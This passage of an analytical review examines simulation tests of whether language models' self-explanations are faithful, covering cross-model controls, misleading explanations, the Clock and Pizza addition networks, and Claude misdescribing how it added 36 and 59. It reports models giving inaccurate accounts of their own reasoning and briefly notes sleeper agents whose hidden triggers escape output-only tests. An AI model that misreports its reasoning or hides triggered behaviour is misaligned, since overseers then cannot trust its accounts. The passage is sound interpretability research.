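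| Teacher family | Own explanations | Cross-model explanations | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Roughly nine tenths of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a different model. A teacher's own explanations have a small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, which is statistically significant in every family. Without explanations, students got somewhat under 30% of predictions wrong, and NSG is a percentage of those errors, so the advantage comes to about 0.5 to 1.2 additional correct predictions per hundred.

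Hong and Roth found something similar in their study of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their student, GPT-5 mini, read one model's reasoning text while predicting another model's answers. Llama's reasoning text raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the student was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two teachers, Mistral and Qwen. This drop looks larger than the one in the previous experiment, but it compares gains from predicting different teachers, and those gains vary whatever the student reads. Mistral's reasoning text, for instance, helped more when the student was predicting Llama (19.0 points) or Qwen (21.8) than when it was predicting Mistral itself (18.4).

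A fairer comparison keeps the teacher fixed and changes the source of the text. When Llama was the teacher, its own reasoning text produced a gain of 24.0 points, and the other models' text produced an average gain of 20.9, or 87% as much. The share was 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen. These shares are close to those in the table, even though the task, models and type of explanation were different.

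These figures can be read in two ways. Explanations may help generically, by reminding the student which features usually matter for heart disease and in which direction. Or different models may give the same answer for the same reasons, having learned from much the same text. GPT-5's explanation could then also be a true account of Claude's answer, and swapping explanations would reduce the gain only slightly, even if the entire gain came from true statements about the teacher's reasons. The control can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict that swapped explanations will work well. It isolates the gain from information specific to the teacher, which could be much smaller than the gain from all true information about the teacher.

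Mayne and colleagues describe one case in which two models clearly differed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired, low-paid employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed that her pay and entry-level job were poor for her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Claude still predicted she would leave. All five students predicted each model's counterfactual answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's. If such cases were common, borrowed explanations would recover much less of the gain than they do. A sharper control would use only question pairs like this one, where two models agree on the original question and disagree on the counterfactual.

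A control with arbitrary content measures generic help more directly. Hong and Roth ran such a control for their explanations that quote a sentence from the passage. For Llama, quoting a random sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. So about a quarter of the gain required no information about what had influenced the teacher.

Some of the remaining three quarters of the gain may come from information about the passage. Hong and Roth describe a student that can see the passage, but the prompts printed in their appendix contain only the two questions, the teacher's answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, any explanation that quotes or describes the passage gives the student facts it needs and otherwise lacks. One of their examples fits this account. The counterfactual question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.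 Without an explanation, the student predicted that the teacher would answer 1890. The teacher's reasoning text included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With that text, the student correctly predicted that the teacher would treat the question as unanswerable.

Another experiment by Hong and Roth suggests the same thing. They trained a smaller student on the explanations and tested it with the passage but no explanation. Sentence quotations had added 9.9 to 16.9 points to the first student's accuracy when it could read them, but training on them changed the smaller student's accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. The students differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, we would expect this result if the quotations had mostly conveyed the contents of the passage, which the smaller student already had. Training on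 reasoning text still added 15.3 points for Llama, though only 3.3 for Mistral.

### Self-knowledge and the remaining advantage

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage of a teacher's own explanations to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information that a model has about its own decisions and an outside observer lacks. If they are right, the advantage matters more than its size suggests, because it would be evidence that models can report something about their own workings.

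The advantage cannot come entirely from models drawing on a private chain of thought when they write explanations. The Gemma 3 models write no private chain of thought and still show an advantage of 1.7 points, although it falls to 0.8 when all four Gemma models are included. In a separate comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both had an advantage with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points, with a wide confidence interval of 4.5 to 13.2, and more reasoning did not steadily increase it.

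The advantage also doesn't have to come from introspection. In a LessWrong summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training. Even more simply, the same learned associations could shape both a model's predictions and its explanations. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with resignation will tend to give weight to tenure when it predicts who will leave, and to mention tenure when asked to explain the prediction. Its explanations would then match its behavior better than another model's would, even if it had no access to the computation that produced the answer and made up the explanations afterward from those associations.

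Mayne and colleagues also conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The cross-model control doesn't test this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had seen nothing of the teacher's behavior. An observer who had studied a few hundred of the teacher's answers might write a more useful explanation than the teacher does. For example, Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations were the least helpful in the study, but it almost always chose the same verdict throughout a dataset, so anyone who had seen enough of its answers could predict it well.

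The paper is also unclear about which students it excluded. The main text excludes students from the families of both the teacher and the model that wrote the explanation, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the writer's family. Under the formula, Qwen3-32B, the least accurate student, would predict Qwen teachers only from explanations borrowed from other models, which would make Qwen's own explanations look better. Because the advantage is only about one prediction in a hundred, even a small imbalance could matter. It is unlikely to explain the entire effect, since no student came from the Claude family and Claude still had an advantage of 2.3 points.

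### What the student brings

The next table shows Mayne and colleagues' results for each student, averaged over the teachers. The false-change columns show how often the student predicted that the teacher would change its answer, among the pairs where the answer stayed the same. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

| Student | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
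|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 33 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 36 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 24 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

Without explanations, every student predicted too many changes. A student shown two records side by side that differ in one or two features may well treat the difference as important. Explanations made this mistake much less common. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 35.4% to 18.2%.

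This correction could account for a large part of the gain, depending on how often the teachers kept their answers. If they did so in 63% of the pairs, the drop in false changes would be enough by itself to produce gpt-oss-20b's gain of 10.9 points. Mayne and colleagues infer that accuracy with explanations is a closer estimate of faithfulness than the gain is, because explanations correct the student's own errors. The opposite conclusion is also possible, because an explanation could correct those errors without being faithful. If it lists six reasons for a verdict, the verdict looks firm and the student will be less inclined to expect a change, whether or not those reasons influenced the teacher. A note saying that this teacher seldom changes its answer over two features might improve the student's predictions as much.

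Hong and Roth's results suggest that explanations do more than make students stick to the original answer. In their study of yes/no questions, the teachers' answers changed more often, for roughly 35% to 53% of the altered questions, and students tended to repeat the original answer too much. GPT-4's explanations reduced how often the stronger of the two students repeated that answer by about 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Explanations thus seem able to correct errors in either direction, which requires some information, though this could be general information about the subject.

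The student's ability matters as well. In the table, the two strongest students gained less than half as much as the others. Dividing by the room for improvement reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, since their NSG is 23% to 24% compared with 33% to 36%. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the teachers better without explanations than Qwen3-32B did with them. Some of what explanations gave the weaker students must therefore be something that a stronger student can work out from the questions and the original answer. (The two strongest students made only about 19,700 predictions each, and the others about 122,200, so differences between the samples may also play a part.)

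Hong and Roth saw the same pattern with two students of different strength. The weaker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger, GPT-4.1, gained about 15. Both figures are too high because the students could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. When GPT-4 wrote both the chains of thought and the follow-up questions, the weaker student's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. Most of the gain came from the student answering more often, on 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

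Hong and Roth recruited 28 volunteers, mostly regular users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers, and required them to answer every question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The explanations raised their average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the changed question. One volunteer read that a national program provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the teacher's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations misled people with a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the teacher's next answer.

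Even with the student and the explanations fixed, the gain depends on how the experimenter changes the question. Hong and Roth compared seven methods of changing it. With GPT-4's chains of thought and the stronger student, adding background facts to the question produced a gain of 1.0 point, because the student was already right 82.2% of the time without the explanation. Replacing a quantifier such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one produced a gain of 23.4 points, from 32.9% to 56.3%. The weaker student had plenty of room to improve on the questions with added facts, and gained 21.5 points on them.

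The choice of student can matter just as much. In their study of Wikipedia passages, Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, as the student. The benefit of quoting Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, although the teacher and the quotations were the same. Reasoning text remained the most helpful explanation, with a gain of 17.9 points. Readers can therefore learn little about the explanations from a gain reported without the student and counterfactuals used to measure it.

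### Negative gains and teacher randomness

The gains also differed widely between datasets, which the overall averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues found an average NSG of only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For six of the 18 teachers, including all four Gemma models, the NSG on the dilemmas was significantly below zero, meaning their explanations made the students' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there, despite an overall NSG of 34%. A smaller test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores, 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, though both scored about 35% on the main datasets.

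One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than deliberately steering into pedestrians. In the counterfactual, the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. All five students had predicted that it would continue, as its explanation implied. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices after citing a similar principle.

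Both models spared the women each time, and neither explanation gave gender as a reason. That is suggestive, but each teacher answered each question only once, and a model with almost no preference between two options may switch by chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary. Mayne and colleagues concede that they can't determine with their method whether such an explanation is faithful, because that would require asking the model the same question many times.

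Randomness in a teacher's answers also limits the maximum NSG. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues asked two teachers the counterfactual questions repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal student that always predicts the teacher's most common answer. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Their actual scores were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's score was 46% of its ceiling and Gemma's was 38%.

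The distance between the scores and the ceilings shows that randomness is not the main obstacle to prediction. Mayne and colleagues take it as a sign that most unfaithfulness isn't due to randomness. But true explanations could still leave a student below the ceiling, because the ideal student knows the teacher's usual answer to every question, and no truthful account of a single answer could convey that much.

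### The rate of highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five students make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For the larger models it was mostly between 6% and 9%, with Gemini 3 Flash lowest at 5.8%. The conference version of their abstract uses the stronger phrase "egregiously misleading".

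Both phrases imply that the explanation caused the errors, but the definition requires only that the students be wrong with the explanation, even if none of them would have been right without it. Students got more than a quarter of predictions wrong without explanations, and some questions are presumably hard for all of them. If the students still get such a question wrong after seeing an explanation, the explanation counts as highly misleading, even if it is true and caused none of the errors.

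Randomness in the teacher's answers adds to the count of highly misleading explanations. Qwen3-32B's ceiling implies that about 6% of its recorded answers differed from its own most common answer. A student with perfect knowledge of the model would get those cases wrong, so randomness could account for much of the model's 7.4% rate of highly misleading explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, about 3% of answers differed from the most common one and the rate was 6.2%, so randomness could account for less than half of it.

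The same problem affects an otherwise reassuring result. Mayne and colleagues found that in the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changing race, sex or age made little difference. They conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of explaining complicated judgments rather than an attempt to hide social bias. But the features with the highest rates of highly misleading explanations also tended to be the ones that most often changed the teacher's answer, and students may find those pairs harder with or without an explanation. Individual cases can also differ from the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, and gave her managerial job as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education, though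 its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

To find misleading explanations, one has to count the predictions they change from right to wrong, as Hase and Potts do. Hong and Roth report such counts for a single student. With Llama's reasoning text, 332 of 1,204 predictions changed from wrong to right and 43 (3.6%) changed from right to wrong.

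## Explanations that predict outputs but misdescribe the computation

Counting the predictions that change from right to wrong identifies explanations that mislead the student about the teacher's outputs. It misses false explanations that lead the student to the right outputs, because these raise the gain. If such an explanation gives the wrong reason but matches the teacher on every case in the test, better-chosen cases would expose it. But no choice of cases would expose an explanation that predicts every output the teacher will ever give and is wrong only about the steps that produce them.

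### A lender that decides by postcode

Suppose a lender approves or declines loans purely by postcode but tells applicants that it decides by income. Of its 1,000 applicants, 950 either have a high income and live in a postcode the lender approves, or have a low income and live in one it rejects. For the other 50, income and postcode would lead to opposite decisions. A student who believes the explanation predicts approval for everyone with a high income and refusal for everyone else. The student is right about the first 950 and wrong about the other 50, and so scores 95% even though the lender never uses income.

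If the student would have scored 70% without an explanation, the false explanation produces a gain of 25 points and an NSG of 0.83, compared with 30 points and an NSG of 1 for the true one. A small test might not distinguish the two explanations, because more than a third of random samples of 20 applicants would include none of the 50.

The explanation is false for all 1,000 applicants, including the 95% whose outcomes it predicts correctly. The lender refuses an applicant with a low income and a rejected postcode, as the explanation predicts, but would have refused her at any income.

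Counterfactuals can expose the error if they change the right things. The table takes that same applicant and changes her application in four ways.

| Change to the application | Student predicts | Lender decides |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, same postcode | Approve | Decline |
| Approved postcode, same income | Decline | Approve |
| Higher income and approved postcode | Approve | Approve |
| Different age only | Decline | Decline |

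The student predicts wrongly when only income or only postcode changes. When both change, as they might when someone gets a better job and moves to a richer area, the student is right again and the false explanation gets credit. For the 950 applicants whose income and postcode agree, the student would score 0% if every test case changed just one of these features and 100% if every case changed both, even though the explanation and the lender stayed the same.

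Counterfactuals taken from real records, like those of Mayne and colleagues, tend to miss the error because few pairs of real applicants differ in income but not in postcode, or the reverse. One applicant in any such pair must be among the 50 exceptions. Invented applicants are easy to produce in any number but may be unlike anything in the teacher's training data. Parcalabescu and Frank also point out that an edit can shift a model's attention to other parts of the input, so that the new answer does not depend on the edit itself.

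Oh and Jin (2026) use a scientific version of the same problem in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* to question what a successful model reveals about the world. In one of their cases, networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers labeling the image's left and right sides. The sick and healthy images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. When researchers swapped the markers between a sick and a healthy patient's images, the networks' output shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer predicted the diagnosis, the networks did only about half as well.

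The way a patient is positioned for the image is a harder case. If positioning goes with the diagnosis in every population anyone can test, a model that uses positioning and a model that detects disease will make identical predictions, however many patients are added. An image of one sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but someone has to arrange that deliberately. This is easier in a simulation test, where the experimenter can run the teacher model on invented applicants, but they will only think to vary postcode if they already suspect the model uses it.

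### Two algorithms for the same sums

If a false explanation predicts the teacher's answer to every question, no change to an application can expose it. Such explanations are possible because different procedures can compute the same function. This contradicts Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning.

The standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping at 59. There are only 3,481 questions, so one can check all of a network's answers. They reported finding at least two different algorithms among networks with perfect accuracy.

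Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two input numbers and returns the number at the resulting angle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

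The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the center at 15°, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the same line but on the other side of the center, at 195°. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

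Either way, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score and outputs the candidate with the highest score. The scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. It doesn't depend on $c$, so it shrinks every candidate's score in the same proportion, and the highest-scoring candidate stays the same. The formula would fail only if the factor were zero, which would require two numbers exactly opposite each other on the circle, and that is impossible with 59 positions.

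A student who doesn't know that the task is addition has a one in 59 chance of guessing each answer. If told that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, the student predicts every answer, for a perfect NSG of 1. The score would be the same if the network used the Pizza algorithm, which would make the explanation false.

Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by examining more than the networks' answers. In a network whose attention weights they had fixed in advance, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. A student who had to predict scores as well as answers might therefore notice something wrong, but students in a simulation test normally predict only the answers.

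The difference also matters when someone alters the network. The trained networks use several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues reduced two of these networks to three circles each, the one they classed as a Clock still answered every question correctly, while the Pizza's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Before the reduction, the two networks had agreed on all 3,481 questions, so a student could not have used those answers to predict how each would respond to it.

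In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks use different algorithms. They downloaded the published Clock and Pizza networks and found that the first layer of both had the disc-shaped pattern expected of a Pizza. They then studied 703 trained networks of four designs. The two designs that had supposedly produced Clocks and Pizzas were almost indistinguishable in which inputs their neurons responded to most strongly. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

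If they are right, the experiment no longer shows that training can produce two algorithms for one task. The argument about explanations still holds, because it requires only one real Pizza network and a false description that predicts its answers. The Clock description is false of a Pizza network even if no Clock network exists.

A related paper by an overlapping team makes it less clear which explanations count as false. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks do an approximate version of this. Each group of neurons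 narrows the answer to a family of candidates, and the families overlap at the correct one. An explanation at this level would be true of both kinds of network, but the extra detail in "It adds the angles" makes it false of a Pizza. Anyone who calls an explanation unfaithful to the computation therefore has to say how detailed they take it to be.

As with modular addition, a network's accuracy at tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones does not show how it computes the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks on this task, and all reached 100% accuracy. To find which internal units carried the running answer, the researchers copied the activity of chosen units from a run on a different sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three,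 and one needed four. In a similar test on six language models, GPT-2 small needed three components to work out whom a sentence referred to, and five models of the same design needed two. The language models are weaker evidence because their accuracy ranged from 98.9% to 99.8%, so their outputs were not identical. The number of components is also a crude description of the mechanism, because two networks could run the same algorithm on different numbers of components.

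### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model can misdescribe its own computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Their trace of the computation showed parallel paths instead. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another handled only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers found the same paths when they gave the model the bare sum and when they traced its answer in the conversation where it went on to describe carrying,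 so it had not switched to the school method for that conversation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without them. It would then describe carrying because textbooks do, regardless of how it computed the answer.

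A simulation test would be unlikely to catch this. A student who follows the school method predicts 95, and predicts every other sum that the model gets right. The two methods could come apart only in the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry makes errors only in sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate of the size could also spoil 32 + 43, which doesn't. (Since most students can add already, the explanation would also produce almost no gain. What the case illustrates is accurate prediction from a false account.)

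The strength of this case as evidence depends on the tracing method. Lindsey and colleagues inferred the steps using a more interpretable replacement they trained for part of Claude, rather than reading them directly from the model. The replacement was built from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others, removed the minor ones, and grouped the rest by hand. They describe these graphs as hypotheses about the original model, to be checked by suppressing or swapping features in the original and observing the effect.

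The table for last digits passed such a check in an unexpected setting, an academic citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active there, and replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

Such experiments are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence that no other mechanism is involved. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in the successful cases, it captured only a fraction of the computation. It treats the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show how the model arrived at them, and it puts whatever the features miss into error terms that nobody can interpret.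 A carrying step could in principle be hidden there. We can therefore be fairly confident that Claude used a rough estimate that its explanation left out, but less confident that it didn't also carry a digit.

The explanation was also partly true, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The trace contradicts the rest of the explanation, which says the model carried a 1 before adding the tens. Tracing does not always find a mismatch. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in a chain of thought, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step Claude had written down, the square root of 64.

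### Self-consistency and the limits of output tests

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests on outputs can establish only self-consistency, which would make the Claude result unsurprising. They compare such a test to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. Even if the story holds up, the officer may not have found a question that would reveal a contradiction, so a verdict of "faithful" is always provisional. A test of the model's internals would be more like a lie detector, which uses signals that a suspect can't easily suppress.

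They also compared the existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks. For one version of Llama 2 on one dataset, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. Some tests examined explanations written after the answer and others examined chains of thought, but the range for chains of thought alone was still 1% to 58%. The oldest model, GPT-2, scored almost exactly 0% or 100% on most of the tests. Its answers hardly ever changed, however the researchers altered the text, so it passed every test in which a faithful model should keep its answer and failed every test in which it should change it.

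These disagreements show that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but some may still measure faithfulness, and each result comes from only 100 examples. The conceptual argument is stronger, and it applies to simulation even though the comparison included no test with a student. A simulation score depends only on the student's predictions and the teacher's outputs. If two teachers give the same outputs and explanations, the student's score is the same for both, even if the explanations accurately describe only one teacher's computation.

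He and colleagues turn this into a theorem about experiments in general. Let $D$ be the average amount of information that one trial gives for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism of which a claim is false, using the best experiment available. If $D$ is zero, then any procedure that wrongly endorses the claim at most 5% of the time will also endorse it at most 5% of the time when it is true, no matter how many trials anyone runs. If $D$ is above zero, a procedure with error rate $\alpha$ that is sure to endorse the true claim needs on average at least

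$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. They built an example with $D = 0$, in which a network with feedback between its units and a chain with no feedback respond identically to every input at a fixed delay. Outputs at that delay never reveal which is which. Recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

*SIFT* (2026) proves a similar limit for detectors of unfaithful chains of thought. If a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism respond identically to every intervention in a fixed set, a detector that sees only those responses must give them the same score. The proof does not rule out detectors that use a wider set of interventions or examine internal states. A wider set is enough to detect the lender's unfaithful explanation, but not to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm by their answers.

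Oh and Jin make a philosophical version of this point, writing that "agreement in behaviour fixes nothing about agreement in structure". They are concerned with scientists who explain a successful model and conclude that nature works the same way. Two models could both predict a phenomenon perfectly even though only one is structured like the phenomenon. A scientist who has the right model believes something true about nature, but only by luck, because her evidence would have been just as good with the other model. Oh and Jin assume that the explanation is faithful to the model, which is what a simulation test is supposed to establish, so their argument doesn't apply directly to simulation tests. But a close parallel does, with the teacher in place of nature and the student's picture of the teacher in place of the model. The student's success is equally good evidence for a true picture and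 for a false one that predicts the same outputs.

This doesn't make a gain worthless as evidence. Take two accounts of a teacher, $E_1$ and $E_2$. After some test results, their relative odds are

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{results})}{P(E_2 \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid E_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid E_2)}.$$

If both accounts predict the same outputs, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Accounts that predict badly become less likely relative to both. Accurate prediction therefore favors an account over those that predict badly, but how likely it is to be true still depends on what else we know. In the addition case, a model trained on human writing would probably describe carrying however it added, so its description is weak evidence that it carried.

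### Explanations that name factors instead of steps

One reply is that most people who ask for an explanation don't want a description of circuits. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her postcode, she has learned the reason, even if she knows nothing about the software. Oh and Jin's definition of a faithful explanation allows for this, since it includes correctly reporting which features a model relies on. The word "joyous" in the example from Siegel and colleagues is also such a feature.

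The argument from many algorithms doesn't work against explanations like this, because all algorithms for a function share the same relationship between inputs and outputs. "The answer depends only on the sum of the two numbers, wrapped at 59" is true of both a Clock and a Pizza. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses the term functional validity for a similar standard, which requires an explanation to reproduce how a system's outputs vary as its inputs change. The paper adds that this standard does not assess internal mechanisms. That is a drawback for someone studying circuits, but not for the loan applicant, who doesn't need to know about them.

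The reply therefore shows that a faithful explanation need not describe the internals, but it does not show that a gain is evidence of faithfulness. "We decided by income" is a false claim about factors, yet it produced a gain of 25 points. A test can support a claim about factors only if it varies those factors separately, so the choice of counterfactuals matters more than the size of the gain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that faithfulness measures in general are not equivalent, so anyone who picks one should explain why.

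Even varying one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has either a low income or a rejected postcode, and an applicant has both. She would still be refused if only her income or only her postcode changed, so an explanation that neither factor matters would predict both results correctly. Only changing the two together reveals that they matter. With 30 yes-or-no items on the form, there are 435 pairs to try and about a billion possible applications, so in practice the experimenter needs some idea of which combinations to test.

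Some factors cited in explanations are also not inputs. Suppose the lender's software estimates each applicant's income from her postcode and bases its decision on that estimate. Editing the income on the form would make no difference, but inspecting the software would reveal that the estimate determines every decision. "We decided by income" is therefore roughly true of the software, though false of the income on the form. Language models often give reasons of this sort, such as that a message seemed hostile, and a test that only edits text can't always establish whether the model represented hostility or reacted to certain words.

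The reply does not work for explanations that describe steps. Claude was asked how it got its answer. If we read its account of carrying as a claim about factors, namely that the answer is whatever the school method would give, then the account does not answer that question. Chains of thought raise the same difficulty more often, because they are written as a sequence of steps. A student may predict the teacher well from the factors a chain of thought mentions even if the teacher never carried out the steps.

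Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is always faithful. This suits claims about factors, which can be true for some inputs and false for others. But a single average is a poor way to express the degree of faithfulness, because the lender's 95% hides a group for whom every prediction was wrong.

Small groups of exceptions matter most when a model has hidden behavior. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger is part of the input, so a true account of the factors that affect the output would have to mention it, even without describing the model's internal mechanisms. But a student could score 100% using an explanation that omits the trigger if the test questions never include it.

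## Faithful explanations that do not help the student

The lender's explanation raised the student's score even though it was false. A true explanation can leave the score unchanged, so a gain of zero does not show that an explanation is unfaithful. The problem may lie with the student or the test questions, or the explanation may not cover what the test changed.

### True accounts that the student cannot use

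A full list of a network's weights is the extreme case. Another network could use it to copy the teacher perfectly, but a person could hardly use it to predict anything.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave people a much shorter list. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. An extra bathroom, for instance, added $350,000 to the predicted price, and an extra square foot added $1,000. A list of the coefficients is mechanistically faithful in the strictest sense, because the model only multiplies the features by them and adds up the results.

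The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a two-feature model and others an eight-feature model, with its coefficients either shown or hidden, and a further group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and on typical apartments the two models made the same predictions after rounding.

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw two coefficients came closest. People who saw eight did worse than even those who saw none, although they could have calculated the prediction from the eight coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

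The harm from eight coefficients is less certain than the benefit from two. The researchers had not planned to make that comparison, and their significance test compared the eight-coefficient group with the other three combined, including the two-coefficient group that had done well. Whether or not the eight coefficients did harm, they were a complete and correct account of the model and did not help people predict it.

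Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching the model's errors. Because the model put a high value on bathrooms, it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also disappeared in a fourth experiment when a message drew attention to the layout. Without that message, seeing even two coefficients made people correct the model less, although showing two coefficients had made the model easiest to predict.

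A language model may make better use of numbers. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built an artificial teacher from a formula with five weighted variables and gave the true weights to GPT-4, the student. They measured its error by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.16 with the weights. A vaguer description of which variables mattered most reduced it to 0.30.

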